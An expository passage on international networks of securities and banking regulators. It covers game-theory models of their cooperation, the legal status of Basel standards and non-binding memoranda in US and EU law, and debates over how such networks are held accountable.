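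Within these limits, the formula makes Verdier's worry about monitoring more precise. A network that cannot punish could still help by raising q, for example by sending members to inspect one another's work. This would do little good where governments care mainly about the next election, because at a δ of 0.45, even certain detection is not enough to sustain cooperation.

Licht doubted that repeated games describe securities regulation well. Regulators change their rules slowly, and firms that have adjusted to a rule make it hard to reverse. Retaliation is also awkward, because a government can aim a tariff at one foreign country, but loosening its disclosure rules exposes its own investors to worse information.

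His doubts apply much less to help with investigations. Ahdieh mentions that a regulator might obtain evidence under a memorandum and then refuse to provide any in return. The partner could then stop answering that regulator's requests, with little harm to its own investors. This suggests that regulators can sometimes solve enforcement problems without a treaty if they can detect the breach and respond in kind.

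Larger groups have more trouble sustaining cooperation, for several reasons that Licht summarizes from the study of international relations. A cheat is harder to identify among many countries than between two, and each member would rather leave the unpleasant work of punishment to someone else.

### Different games for different securities rules

Licht's broader aim was to show that securities regulators play several games at once. He modeled each issue as a single round in which two regulators choose simultaneously whether to cooperate and cannot make binding promises. He also assumed that each regulator faithfully serves its country. His payoffs only rank the outcomes from 1 to 4, because he thought more precise numbers would be arbitrary. Even this simple setting allows 78 distinct games, one of which is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

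Rules on what companies must disclose to investors can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma. When a company lists its shares in two countries and one of them demands detailed reports, investors in both can read them. The other country can therefore keep lax rules that appeal to companies while its investors still get the information. Each regulator most prefers to be lax while the other is strict, then for both to be strict, then for both to be lax, and least prefers to be strict alone.

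Licht thought this problem called for a strong central organization, or at least one that could link different issues. If one country wants stricter disclosure abroad and the other wants changes in how its partner regulates stockbrokers, a package deal may suit both. This helped him explain why the European Union had achieved much more than IOSCO. The EU's members had given it authority over many subjects, and its securities rules were part of a broader effort to build a single market. IOSCO had about 135 members, a very small staff and no comparable powers.

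Other securities rules led him to other games. The following table draws on his article and on Ahdieh's summary of its later parts.

| Subject | Game | What regulators need |
|---|---|---|
| What companies disclose | Prisoner's Dilemma | Enforcement, or a trade with another issue |
| How companies present their accounts | Battle of the Sexes | A way to settle on one standard |
| Fraud | Harmony or Stag Hunt | Cheaper cooperation, or assurance that others will act |
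| Insider trading | Harmony, Stag Hunt or a game between unequal states | Assurance, or a trade or face-saving concession |

In a Harmony game, each side gains by cooperating whatever the other does. Two regulators who both want to catch fraudsters may need a network only to make cooperation easier. Cooperation is more fragile in a Stag Hunt, where each side gains by cooperating only if the other does too. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag without help gets nothing. Similarly, a regulator may be willing to prosecute insider trading only if foreign regulators do so too, because it fears driving business abroad.

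Ahdieh gives payoffs for the Stag Hunt of 4 each if both pursue the stag, 1 for pursuing a hare and −1 for pursuing the stag alone. If p is the chance that the partner will cooperate, the expected payoff from pursuing the stag is 4p − (1 − p), which at least matches the hare's payoff of 1 when p is 0.4 or more. Each side therefore needs only 40 percent confidence that the other will cooperate, which regular meetings might provide without any power to punish. According to Ahdieh, fellow legal scholar Chris Brummer agreed that networks can help with problems of trust but thought that conflicting philosophies and competition between financial centers were usually greater obstacles. Brummer favored more exclusive clubs of regulators to deal with them.

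### Domestic pressure in favor of cooperation

Pierre-Hugues Verdier treats domestic pressure mainly as a reason regulators cannot keep agreements. The political scientist David Singer (2004), in *Capital Rules*, used it to explain why some financial regulators campaign for international standards while others resist them.

In his model, the regulator is an agent of the legislature, which will intervene if the financial system becomes unstable or if domestic firms lose too much business to foreign rivals. Strict rules reduce the danger of instability but can make firms less competitive. Most of the time the regulator can find a rule that is strict enough to keep the system stable and lenient enough to keep domestic firms competitive. It then has little need for an international standard, which would limit its freedom.

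Suppose banks must hold capital worth at least 4 percent of their loans to keep the public's confidence, but start losing customers to foreign banks if they have to hold more than 5 percent. A regulator can meet both conditions by requiring 4.5 percent. If a series of bank failures then raises the minimum for public confidence to 6 percent, no national rule can meet both. An international standard can, if it makes foreign banks hold 6 percent too. In Singer's account, regulators seek harmonization when no national rule can meet both conditions.

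The model is more specific than the claim that globalization creates a need for cooperation. It implies that a loss of confidence or a surge in foreign competition should come shortly before a regulator proposes a standard. But a foreign regulator whose banks are stable and winning business has no such reason to accept the proposal, so the model explains why one side wants an agreement better than why both sides sign it. The pressure may also fade. Pierre-Hugues Verdier later observed in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* (2013) that efforts to impose stricter financial standards after a crisis succeed only in very specific circumstances and tend to peter out.

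In *The Choice between Formal and Informal Governance* (2012), the political scientist Daniel Verdier (not Pierre-Hugues Verdier) uses domestic pressure to explain whether governments need a treaty. If everyone harmed by an activity lives abroad, they can't vote against the government that permits it. Their own government has to bargain for them, and since each side would gain by cheating, it will want a binding treaty with a procedure for dealing with breaches.

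An activity can harm people at home as well as abroad, which Daniel Verdier calls a two-level externality. A factory may pollute the air on both sides of a border, and a reckless bank can damage domestic banks before it damages foreign ones. The domestic victims can put pressure on their own government, and if they are well organized, it has reason to act whatever other countries do. Regulators can then coordinate informally, perhaps to ensure that foreign competitors face similar rules, and rely on domestic groups for enforcement.

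He illustrates the two routes with American steel tariffs. In the 1890s, steelmakers asked Congress to keep high tariffs, and farmers and other domestic opponents helped defeat them. In 2003, the Bush administration lifted its steel tariffs after the European Union and six other countries won a case at the World Trade Organization.

Daniel Verdier goes further and argues that domestic conflict makes a treaty inefficient as well as unnecessary. Like Roger, he points to opponents who can block ratification. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a majority large enough to regulate at home may be too small to ratify. Verdier also explains how an informal arrangement could last without a treaty. He applies the theory to 150 years of trade and currency policy, and describes this as a check on its plausibility, not a test of its validity.

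This argument is weaker if the victims do not organize. Many people lose a little when a bank takes excessive risks, while the bank's owners and managers may gain a great deal, so the owners and managers have more reason to lobby. In that case, domestic politics will push the regulator toward laxity, as Pierre-Hugues Verdier expects. The two Verdiers' predictions about banking therefore depend on which domestic groups have more influence, which game theory alone cannot determine.

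### Finding out which game regulators are playing

Such facts can change the strictness game. Suppose that being lax lowers each government's payoff by c because of trouble with its own citizens. A lax government now gets 5 − c against a strict partner and 1 − c against a lax one, while a strict government still gets 3 and 0. If c is below 1, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. If c is above 2, each government does best by being strict whatever the other does, so there is no enforcement problem.

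When c is between 1 and 2, each government wants to be lax if the other is strict, and strict if the other is lax. This is the game of Chicken, also called Hawk–Dove, in which two drivers race toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In each of its two stable outcomes, one country bears the burden of strictness alone. An outside observer could easily misjudge c enough to choose the wrong game and therefore recommend the wrong remedy.

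Researchers can be tempted to infer the game from the result, calling it a coordination problem if regulators cooperate and a Prisoner's Dilemma if they fail. Used this way, the theory would explain nothing because it would fit every case. Licht came close to this problem when he noticed that IOSCO was working on disclosure standards even though, under his model, it had little chance of success. He concluded that its members might be wasting their time, or that some parts of disclosure might not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

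To avoid circular explanations, researchers need to identify the payoffs from facts they can observe before negotiations end. For financial rules, Beth Simmons's *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) took the United States and Britain as the dominant centers and asked whether other countries had reasons to copy their rules, and whether the dominant centers suffered if the others did not. An offshore center that profits from secrecy, for example, has little reason to copy strict rules against money laundering, and its refusal harms the centers that have them. In that case, we would expect political pressure to do more than market forces to spread the rules. Katharina Holzinger similarly argued that scholars of environmental standards should examine the characteristics of a common good, and the social context in which governments provide it, before they assume a Prisoner's Dilemma.

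Even a careful classification may cover only part of an issue. Regulators can agree on the format of a company report while competing over how much it must reveal, and there is similar uncertainty about the testing of AI systems. The models also take each government's preferences as given. Slaughter expected officials to persuade one another and to care about their standing among colleagues, which would change the payoffs. A researcher who fixes the payoffs in advance cannot tell whether this happened.

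A network may survive even if it does not suit the problem it addresses. In his 2013 article, Pierre-Hugues Verdier traced financial regulation's reliance on soft law partly to history. The designers of the postwar monetary system assumed strict limits on capital movements, so they created no treaty organization to regulate private international finance. When that system collapsed in the 1970s, regulators faced new problems but had no authority to create formal institutions, so they built informal ones. In his view, the arrangement has lasted partly because regulators want to keep their authority, financial firms resist costly rules, and powerful governments can exert their influence more easily in informal bodies than in strong collective institutions.

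## What legal texts say about the networks' authority

Neither a memorandum nor a common standard can give a regulator powers that its own country's law withholds. A statute gives a national agency its powers, for example to set capital requirements for banks. The agency may use them when it signs a non-binding arrangement with its foreign counterparts or endorses a common standard. The standard becomes law only in countries that adopt it, by statute or through a rule that the agency has the power to make. A bank that holds too little capital therefore breaks its own country's rule, and the supervisor who penalizes it uses powers granted by that country's legislature. Agencies that only help with one another's investigations do not need a domestic rule that adopts a standard.

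### The Basel Committee's charter

Under section 3 of its *Charter*, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) has no "formal supranational authority" and its decisions lack legal force, so it relies on its members' commitments. The committee also has no legal personality, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, so the law does not recognize it as an entity with its own rights and duties.

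The commitments are nevertheless demanding. Members promise to implement the committee's standards at home by the committee's deadline, to undergo reviews of how well their rules match those standards, and to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". Each member should send someone senior enough to commit the whole organization, such as its head of banking supervision. A group of central bank governors and heads of supervision endorses the committee's major decisions, and the charter gives legislatures no role.

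Under section 12 of the Basel Committee's charter, the committee expects members to bring its standards into national law through "each jurisdiction's rule-making process". The standards are minimums, so members may adopt stricter rules. The drafters evidently accepted that national law would sometimes prevent exact adoption, since a member that cannot avoid departing from the wording should seek the closest equivalent it can.

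In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required bank regulators to find alternatives to credit ratings for judging the quality of banks' assets. In *Sovereignty Mismatch and the New Administrative Law*, the legal scholar David Zaring (2013) observed that this was hard to reconcile with the Basel standards, which relied extensively on credit ratings. The American agencies on the Basel Committee had to obey Congress, whatever they had agreed to in Basel.

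American agencies must also follow domestic procedure when they adopt a standard. They normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them and explain the final version, which firms can challenge in court. The committee holds its own public consultation on draft standards, normally for 90 days, but no court reviews the result. Zaring asks whether a domestic comment period satisfies the law if regulators have already made the important choices abroad. An agency can still change its proposal in response to comments, but it then departs from a text it has promised other countries it will adopt.

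The committee has far more influence than these legal provisions suggest. Many countries outside it have adopted its standards, and they must have done so for reasons other than its charter, because only members made the promises in it.

### Decisions taken after a treaty

Even a treaty does not necessarily give legal force to what its members decide later. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to phase out the pesticide methyl bromide but could decide at later meetings to permit some critical uses. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that an EPA rule broke the conditions in those later decisions. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the argument, treating the decisions as political commitments between governments that American courts could not enforce as law.

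Zaring quotes the constitutional reasoning behind the ruling. If courts could enforce the decisions like a statute, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or let other governments amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The court interpreted the law to avoid both results. In a 2008 shipping case, the same court remarked that the Coast Guard could not lawfully hand its decisions on port and waterway safety to the International Maritime Organization.

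A regulators' network has a weaker claim to legal authority than the members of the Montreal Protocol did, because the Senate never approved a treaty creating it. The ruling limits what courts will enforce but does not stop an agency from voluntarily following an international decision. A bank regulator may copy a Basel standard word for word if its statute leaves it that choice.

Congress can also write a non-binding text into law. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) gives the example of the Kimberley Process, a non-binding scheme to keep conflict diamonds out of world trade. Congress put it into effect through the Clean Diamond Trade Act, so an American importer who ignores the scheme's requirements may break a federal statute.

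### The wording of a memorandum

Most memoranda between regulators never reach a court, and their drafters try to keep courts from having to interpret them. Bradley and colleagues quote a typical disclaimer, under which the memorandum "does not impose any legally binding obligation on the Authorities or supersede domestic law". Therefore, if one agency breaks its promises, the other cannot claim reparations or use the countermeasures that international law permits against a state that breaks a treaty.

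Under the State Department's regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), the key factor in whether a document is binding is whether the parties intend to be legally bound, even if they call it a memorandum. An agreement between two agencies can be a binding international agreement, just as one between two governments can. Vague wording usually indicates that an agreement is not binding. For example, a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is too general to enforce.

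Careless drafting can create an obligation that nobody wanted. The State Department advises American negotiators to write "should" or "intend to" in a non-binding text, and to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake". Governments have still disagreed about whether the texts they signed were binding. In the 1990s, the United States considered certain defense memoranda with Australia, Canada and Britain binding, while the other three regarded them as political commitments. Such disagreements arise partly because some lawyers look mainly for the parties' intentions, while others rely on the text, subject and context.

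In the United States, an agency must consult the State Department before it signs a binding agreement, but not before it signs a non-binding one. Some agencies ask the department for advice anyway. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that this meant exchanging emails, in which the department's treaty office might ask the agency to change "shall" to "intend to".

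Similar agreements between regulators can differ in whether they are legally binding. In 2013, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed with its counterparts in Australia and Vietnam to exchange technical information on nuclear safety. The arrangement with Australia was non-binding and the one with Vietnam was binding, although their content varied little.

Agencies often choose non-binding agreements because they are unsure they can keep their commitments. An EPA official explained that the agency often lacks dedicated money or a legislative mandate for its work with foreign partners, and does not want a legal obligation to continue if its budget shrinks. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration's legal guidance requires a binding agreement for any transfer of money or staff. If the agency runs a paid safety workshop in Rwanda, for example, it wants to be able to enforce repayment,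 and it needs liability waivers to protect its trainers.

The partner agency's national law can also limit what it may sign. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official, agencies in Canada, Australia and India can sign only non-binding arrangements on their own authority. A binding agreement has to go to a higher level of government, which can take years.

Some of these countries nevertheless keep their foreign ministries more closely involved than the United States does. Under British guidance, departments should send every draft memorandum to the foreign ministry for clearance. Canada requires central approval, usually from the foreign ministry, and also cabinet approval if the document would greatly change Canadian policy. German agencies are supposed to submit their drafts to the foreign ministry, which replaces treaty language with softer wording. Agencies may not always follow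 such rules. The Czech foreign ministry keeps a central registry, but its legal adviser acknowledged that some memoranda never reach his department.

### Counting the agreements

Before Bradley and colleagues began their study, nobody had a central collection of American agencies' non-binding agreements. The researchers examined 82 agencies and offices and found substantial online collections at only 11 agencies. They filed 23 requests under the Freedom of Information Act for unclassified agreements from 1989 to 2019. The researchers sued when the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security were slow to respond.

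By May 2023, researchers had collected more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements from 34 agencies. These documents typically look like treaties, with numbered articles and provisions for withdrawal, but the parties did not intend them to be binding. The researchers also built a separate database of more than 800 joint statements, which the White House and the State Department issued mostly after high-level meetings.

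Many of the formal agreements cover regulators' ordinary business. About 57 percent dealt with regulatory cooperation and 53 percent with the exchange of information, while 12 percent aimed to secure compliance with laws or regulations. Many agreements did more than one of these things. The researchers assigned the categories by searching for phrases such as "exchange of information", so the figures measure what agencies wrote down, not how much information they later exchanged or how often they kept their promises.

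Negotiators often ignore the State Department's advice on wording. In the search, about 45 percent of the formal agreements contained "shall". The proportion was 31 percent among those that expressly disclaimed any binding effect, where the word probably does little harm. It was 56 percent among those with no such disclaimer, which a foreign partner could more easily misunderstand.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission each had 101 agreements in the database, whereas the Federal Reserve Board had only four. The Federal Reserve belongs to the Basel Committee, but the database excludes standards issued by international bodies and promises to meet them. It also excludes oral agreements and exchanges of letters that produced no joint text. The data are therefore much more informative about networks that share information or help with enforcement than about networks that harmonize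 rules.

Many documents were also missing. The Defense Department identified more than 6,000 that might fall under the request, but had produced only several hundred by the time the researchers finished. Some agencies had incomplete records, and older papers were harder to find because nobody had digitized them.

This last gap makes growth hard to measure. The database contains more agreements from recent decades, but the same pattern would appear if agencies had lost their files from the 1990s. Bradley and colleagues think the increase is real because nearly all the officials they interviewed reported one, as did most of the foreign experts they surveyed. Over the same period, binding executive agreements, which presidents make without a Senate vote, fell from an average of 257 a year under President Clinton to 148 under President Obama. Agencies may have replaced one form with the other,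 but the totals alone are not enough to establish this. The number of non-binding agreements jumped in 2013, a year after Obama issued an order encouraging agencies to cooperate with foreign regulators, but the researchers could not establish that the order was the cause.

### What American agencies must report

For decades, American agencies could sign non-binding agreements without telling Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive branch to report international agreements other than treaties, but the State Department applied it only to binding ones. Congress extended the requirement to some non-binding documents in the defense authorization act for 2023, and the change took effect that September.

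The U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* now requires an agency that concludes a "qualifying non-binding instrument" to send the text to the State Department within 15 days, with a description of the legal authority for it. Each month, the secretary of state must send new instruments to the leaders of both houses of Congress and to the committees responsible for foreign affairs. The department must publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect.

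A non-binding document qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of one of the two foreign affairs committees has written to the secretary about it. The second condition can be met only if those members already know the document exists. The act excludes any document made under the legal authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, even if it is highly significant.

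Many regulators' memoranda probably fall outside the duty to report to Congress. Under its regulations, the State Department judges a document's significance by factors including whether it starts an important new policy or merely continues existing cooperation, whether it affects the rights of people in the United States, and whether it requires changes to American law. A technical document can qualify if it matters a great deal to relations with another country, but routine sharing of information for law enforcement does not by itself make a document significant. The department will also usually not send Congress documents that come from the regular work of international forums and become public within 30 days, which could exempt many network standards.

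Bradley and colleagues feared that the department would read "significant" narrowly. Its annual digest of important developments in international law had mentioned 112 formal non-binding agreements for 1989 to 2019, less than 5 percent of the more than 2,300 that the researchers had found for the same period.

The first official audit found problems even with the documents the department did report. *International Commitments* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department reported 311 binding agreements and qualifying instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late at least once. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time and did not collect information from agencies about the legal authority for their non-binding instruments.

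The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) examined the statements of legal authority that the State Department had published for non-binding instruments through July 2026. All of them relied solely on Article II of the Constitution, which the department interprets as giving the president authority to communicate with foreign governments. That authority may explain why an official can make a promise abroad, but the statements do not identify the statute that would allow a regulator to demand a bank's records or change a capital rule to keep the promise.

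Failure to report a memorandum does not make it invalid. Under the regulations, noncompliance does not change a non-binding instrument's status or give anyone a right to sue, though the statute itself may provide one. On August 31, 2026, a federal district court allowed the publisher of *Lawfare*, an online publication on national security law, to proceed with a suit over late and missing publication. The court held that the publisher could claim an injury because the statute entitles the public to the information, but it did not decide whether the State Department had broken the law.

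### Who may sign for the European Union

In the European Union, the main legal disputes have been about which institution may approve an arrangement. The European Commission enforces competition law and conducts much of the Union's business with other countries. The Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, normally concludes the Union's treaties. Three judgments of the Court of Justice show what the Commission may do without the Council.

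In 1991, the Commission signed an agreement with the United States on cooperation in competition cases, which included the positive comity procedure. France challenged the Commission's act, and the court annulled it in 1994 in case C-327/91. The Commission had argued that it already had the power to enforce competition law within Europe. The court held that the power to decide cases there did not include the power to conclude an agreement that bound the European Community. The agreement survived because the Council and the Commission approved it together in 1995.

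France brought another challenge after the Commission negotiated guidelines with American officials on regulatory cooperation and transparency. This time, in case C-233/02 (2004), the court ruled for the Commission. It treated the parties' intention as decisive and found that they had meant to apply the guidelines voluntarily, so the Commission did not have to follow the procedure for treaties. But the judges added that the Commission did not have authority to adopt a text simply because it was non-binding. The Commission still had to respect the division of powers among the institutions.

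The court decided case C-660/13 on that qualification in 2016. The Commission had signed an addendum to a memorandum with Switzerland, under which the Swiss would contribute money after Croatia joined the Union. The addendum was non-binding, but the Council had not approved the final text. The court annulled the Commission's decision to sign. It held that judging whether the result of the negotiations served the Union's interests was policy-making, which the treaties assign to the Council. To avoid disruption, the court kept the decision's effects in place until a new decision replaced it.

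An American agency can avoid most outside approval by making a document non-binding, but the Commission may still need the Council's consent. It is less clear how often the Commission needs that consent for technical work between regulators, since the Swiss memorandum involved a government's financial contribution and the consequences of enlargement. The three rulings also concern the division of power among the Union's institutions, so they do not determine what a national agency, such as the French markets regulator, may sign under French law.

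Some European agencies have an express power to make such arrangements. The regulation that established the European Banking Authority allows it to enter into administrative arrangements with foreign supervisors, provided that these create no legal obligations for the Union or its member states. The authority's memorandum with New York's financial regulator therefore had to be non-binding.

### Permission to share confidential files

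An agency's promise to share information has little value if the law forbids the disclosure. Banks and other firms must give their regulators a great deal of sensitive information, and legislatures usually restrict what officials may do with it. Two agencies cannot lift those restrictions by agreement. A non-binding memorandum is not law, so an official who relied on one to disclose a secret would have no legal excuse.

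In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorizes them to. Congress has therefore given some agencies specific permission to share it. Section 24 of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC give non-public records to foreign authorities if they provide suitable assurances of confidentiality. The SEC can record those assurances in a memorandum, but its permission to share comes from the statute. About a fifth of the formal agreements that Bradley and colleagues collected contained promises of confidentiality.

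When Congress has not authorized an agency to share confidential information with foreign regulators, the agency's willingness to cooperate is not enough. Companies planning a large merger must file detailed information with the American antitrust agencies, and the statute that requires these filings also restricts their disclosure, with no general exception for foreign competition authorities. The agencies therefore ask the companies to waive this protection, and companies often agree because they want the authorities reviewing a merger in different countries to reach compatible decisions. Without a waiver, officials can discuss their general approach to a case but cannot share the filings.

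An agency that receives foreign records faces the opposite problem, because freedom of information laws may require it to release them. A memorandum cannot override those laws any more than it can override a secrecy law. Under section 24, however, the SEC cannot be forced to release records from a foreign securities authority if that authority has determined in good faith that publication would break its own law, and if the SEC obtained the records through an approved procedure or under a memorandum of understanding. A non-binding memorandum can therefore help to produce a binding legal result, but only because Congress included such memoranda in the statute.

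The European Union's directive on bank supervision allows supervisors to agree to exchange confidential information with authorities outside the Union only if those authorities' secrecy rules are at least equivalent to the Union's own. A foreign supervisor cannot make up for weaker protection in its national law by promising confidentiality.

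## Who holds the networks accountable

American regulators may already have agreed with foreign regulators on the main terms of a new capital rule by the time they ask the public to comment on it. Critics have objected to this since the 1990s, but for several different reasons, and a remedy for one problem can leave another unsolved or make it worse.

### What the critics fear

The most common complaint is that officials shape rules out of sight of legislatures and the public. The international lawyer Philip Alston raised it in a critique of Slaughter's 1997 article, warning of "a move away from arenas of relative transparency into the back rooms" (quoted in Slaughter 2001, *The Accountability of Government Networks*). He added that networks bypass the national political arenas that the United States and other advocates of democracy consider so important.

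Picciotto (1997), in *Networks in International Economic Integration*, blamed informality and secrecy for the networks' "chronic lack of legitimacy". For example, when two countries tax the same multinational company, their officials may settle between themselves how to divide its profits. Tax authorities generally did not publish these settlements, and the company might have little part in the talks and get no detailed reasons for the outcome. Officials valued confidentiality because it gave them flexibility to reconcile national and international decisions, but Picciotto thought this flexibility could look arbitrary to everyone else. Many of these talks took place under tax treaties, so a treaty does not guarantee openness.

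Other critics worry about officials' loyalty. Regulators who have similar training and meet regularly may come to treat political choices as technical ones, and care more about their profession's opinion than their voters'. Picciotto argued that expert techniques get much of their power from seeming objective. He cited Raymond Mikesell's memoir of the negotiations that created the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which describes how experts chose politically acceptable quotas for the countries but presented them as scientific. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued, more cynically, that bank regulators adopted the Basel capital standards to protect their own autonomy, and that Japanese officials used the agreement to gain more discretion at home. Slaughter discusses his argument in her 2004 book.

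Critics also argue that powerful states and well-organized firms dominate the networks. In Picciotto's account of the 1988 capital standards, Paul Volcker, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, approached the governor of the Bank of England, apparently without the knowledge of the Basel Committee's chair. The two central banks reached an agreement that threatened to exclude Tokyo, Frankfurt and Paris. Japan then negotiated a modified version, and the committee worked out the details with commercial banks. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, complained that industry dominated most of the working groups that harmonize standards under trade agreements.

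Countries outside a network may have to follow rules they had no part in writing. In the early 2000s, the Basel Committee's members came from about a dozen rich countries, and the IOSCO committee that did most of the important work was similarly exclusive. Better democratic control within the member countries would not solve this, because people in outside countries do not vote there.

### Slaughter's replies

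Slaughter replies that a network's members are national officials who remain answerable at home. Elected leaders appoint many of them, and national law limits what they may do. She also asks why central bankers should face tighter political control when they work with foreigners than when they work alone, since many countries deliberately protect them from political pressure. This answers the charge of technocracy well where a legislature has knowingly created an independent agency, but it does little to answer the charge of secrecy, because a legislature cannot hold officials to account for a bargain it has not heard about.

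Approval by elected leaders does not necessarily help the legislature. Slaughter cites John Peterson's finding that American and European leaders cooperated in the 1990s to favor some domestic interest groups over others. She worries that consumers, environmentalists and workers may lose influence when leaders encourage only some contacts between officials. Legislatures have more control over networks inside treaty organizations, at least in theory, because they approved the organization and can restrict its funding.

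Slaughter thinks governments should recognize that regulators now work both at home and abroad, and hold them accountable at home for both. She writes that they may have two faces but "still have only one audience". But she also wants regulators to consider the global interest, and says that an environmental regulator might sometimes have to accept much tighter restrictions than her constituents want. Heads of state make similar compromises, but voters can remove them more easily than they can remove the head of an independent agency. This part of her proposal would give critics more reason to worry about officials' loyalty.

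Slaughter rejects the claim by some defenders of networks that they are mere "talking shops" whose proposals still have to go through domestic procedures. An official who wants guidance, and gets plenty of it from consultants, can safely adopt a practice that a worldwide body of regulators recommends. The body therefore has influence even if it makes no rules, and most of the information goes from rich countries to poorer ones. Slaughter still thinks fears of a secret rule-making cabal are exaggerated, and points out that later attempts to agree on common rules failed in both the Basel Committee and IOSCO. But we can learn little from those failures about whether the public would have had a say if the negotiators had succeeded.

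Slaughter's second reply is that governments can make networks public. A network could have a website that links to its members' sites, so that citizens of any country could find out what the network was working on. This would reduce secrecy, though she acknowledges that publishing the minutes of countless meetings could overwhelm readers. She also quotes the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who asked how people can know "which documents" to request if they do not know what is going on.

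Publicity could also increase the influence of organized interests. A large bank can pay people to read every draft and lobby every member, while most of its depositors will never hear of the committee. Including campaign groups would add other views, but the political scientist Martin Shapiro objected that this favors "experts and enthusiasts", who do not represent the wider public. Slaughter's compromise is to consult outsiders but make identifiable officials responsible for final decisions.

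Slaughter also wanted Congress to make agencies report the purpose and result of each foreign contact, and to find out which interest groups had access to the agencies. Congress has since extended a reporting law, which now covers the texts of some non-binding agreements. These texts would not reveal how often an agency met foreign regulators or which interest groups it consulted beforehand.

Legislators could also form networks of their own. Slaughter's examples include Global Legislators for a Balanced Environment, founded in 1989, and the Parliamentary Network on the World Bank, which held its first conference in 2000. If banking committees in several countries shared information, they could catch a regulator that blamed foreigners for a rule it had proposed itself. Members would still depend on their domestic powers to demand documents or change the law, and those powers vary widely between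 countries. Legislators from a country outside the regulators' network would have no official of their own to question.

In *Disaggregated Sovereignty*, Slaughter (2004) proposes five norms of fair dealing for outsiders: global deliberative equality, legitimate difference, positive comity, checks and balances, and subsidiarity, or taking decisions at the lowest practical level. Under global deliberative equality, a network would publish clear criteria for joining, admit any country that met them, and let every member help set the agenda and challenge proposals. Legitimate difference means regulators should presume another country's rule deserves recognition unless it violates some fundamental principle.

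These norms address the outsiders' complaint more directly than accountability at home does. But a network could still require members to have reached a certain level of economic development, which might exclude most poor countries, and Slaughter does not want every network to become a miniature United Nations. She also concedes that members who can speak may not be listened to, and that powerful members will still influence the others through training and advice. Weaker countries can respond by organizing among themselves, as securities regulators in southern Africa have done. The norms are informal, so they would restrain powerful regulators only if those regulators chose to follow them.

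### Administrative law for global bodies

Administrative law governs how agencies make decisions, for example by requiring them to consult the public. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, proposed developing similar law for bodies that regulate across borders. They rejected the argument that these bodies are accountable enough because they answer to states, which in turn answer to voters and courts. They argued that decisions made abroad constrained national regulators so much that the formal need to implement them at home no longer gave a country meaningful independence.

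The proposal by Kingsbury and colleagues covers networks of regulators as well as treaty organizations, national agencies that carry out international schemes, and some private bodies. It has four main elements. A body should give notice of what it plans to do, let affected people participate, give reasons for its decision, and allow effective review of the result. They deliberately aimed for less than global democracy, which they considered illusory at the time.

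Governments can make the networks more accountable in two ways. One is to extend domestic procedures to agencies' work abroad. The American Bar Association recommended that federal agencies periodically invite public comment on significant harmonization work, refer major issues to advisory committees where possible, and keep a public file of relevant documents. Such rules would make one country's negotiators more open but would not bind those from other countries. The other way is to build the procedures into the international body itself.

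The Basel Committee's public consultation on draft standards follows the second approach, providing notice and a chance to participate. A consumer group in Kenya, whose regulators do not belong to the committee, can read a draft and object to it. A legislator in a member country can ask the national regulator to explain the draft before the committee finalizes it.

But consultation reduces secrecy more than inequality. The Kenyan group has no vote, and if the committee ignores a sound objection, no court can make it reconsider. Consultation starts only once there is a draft, so it would have done little to change who made the first offer in 1988. Large banks can also afford to write longer and more technical comments than anyone else.

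Researchers could test whether consultation changes standards by comparing drafts with final versions and checking whose comments the committee followed. This comparison would miss private lobbying before the draft appeared, and the committee might have made the same changes without the comments.

Kingsbury and colleagues recognized that better procedures might entrench the powerful. If people come to see a network as a legitimate administrator, its dominant members may find it easier to keep control, and Western ideas of law may spread further. But describing what these bodies do as administration could also help critics. Small developing countries may already feel that global institutions administer them on behalf of industrialized countries, which face much less intrusive outside regulation. If this is called administration, the small countries could ask for the kind of hearing and review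 that a firm expects from its domestic regulator.

### Too free or too constrained?

Alston and Picciotto fear that networks free regulators from democratic control at home. Pierre-Hugues Verdier, by contrast, argues that domestic constituencies constrain regulators too much for them to cooperate reliably for the common good. Closer supervision by legislatures would address Alston and Picciotto's concern, but if Verdier is right, it could also give domestic firms another way to demand lenient treatment.

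Both critiques can be true if some domestic groups have more control over regulators than others. In Picciotto's account of the 1988 negotiations, for example, regulators worked out of sight of voters but in close contact with banks. Picciotto also anticipated part of Verdier's argument by observing that officials in single-issue networks find it hard to trade concessions. He therefore thought that officials could escape democratic scrutiny and still have trouble agreeing.

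The best evidence would come from cases where regulators' professional judgment conflicts with their domestic industry's interests. Suppose most bank supervisors favor higher capital requirements, but the banks in one country strongly oppose them. If that country's supervisor supports the strict standard and enforces it fully, the fear that technocrats have too much freedom becomes more plausible. If the supervisor demands exemptions or enforces the standard loosely, the case supports Verdier. Researchers would need records of negotiating positions and inspections, many of which are confidential.

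Researchers could also compare agencies within the same network. If professional loyalty dominates, independent agencies should take similar positions even when their domestic industries want different things. If domestic pressure dominates, their positions should follow what those industries want, and should change when a legislature threatens an agency's budget or powers. To find out whether firms have more control than voters, researchers would need cases where the legislature and the industry wanted different rules.

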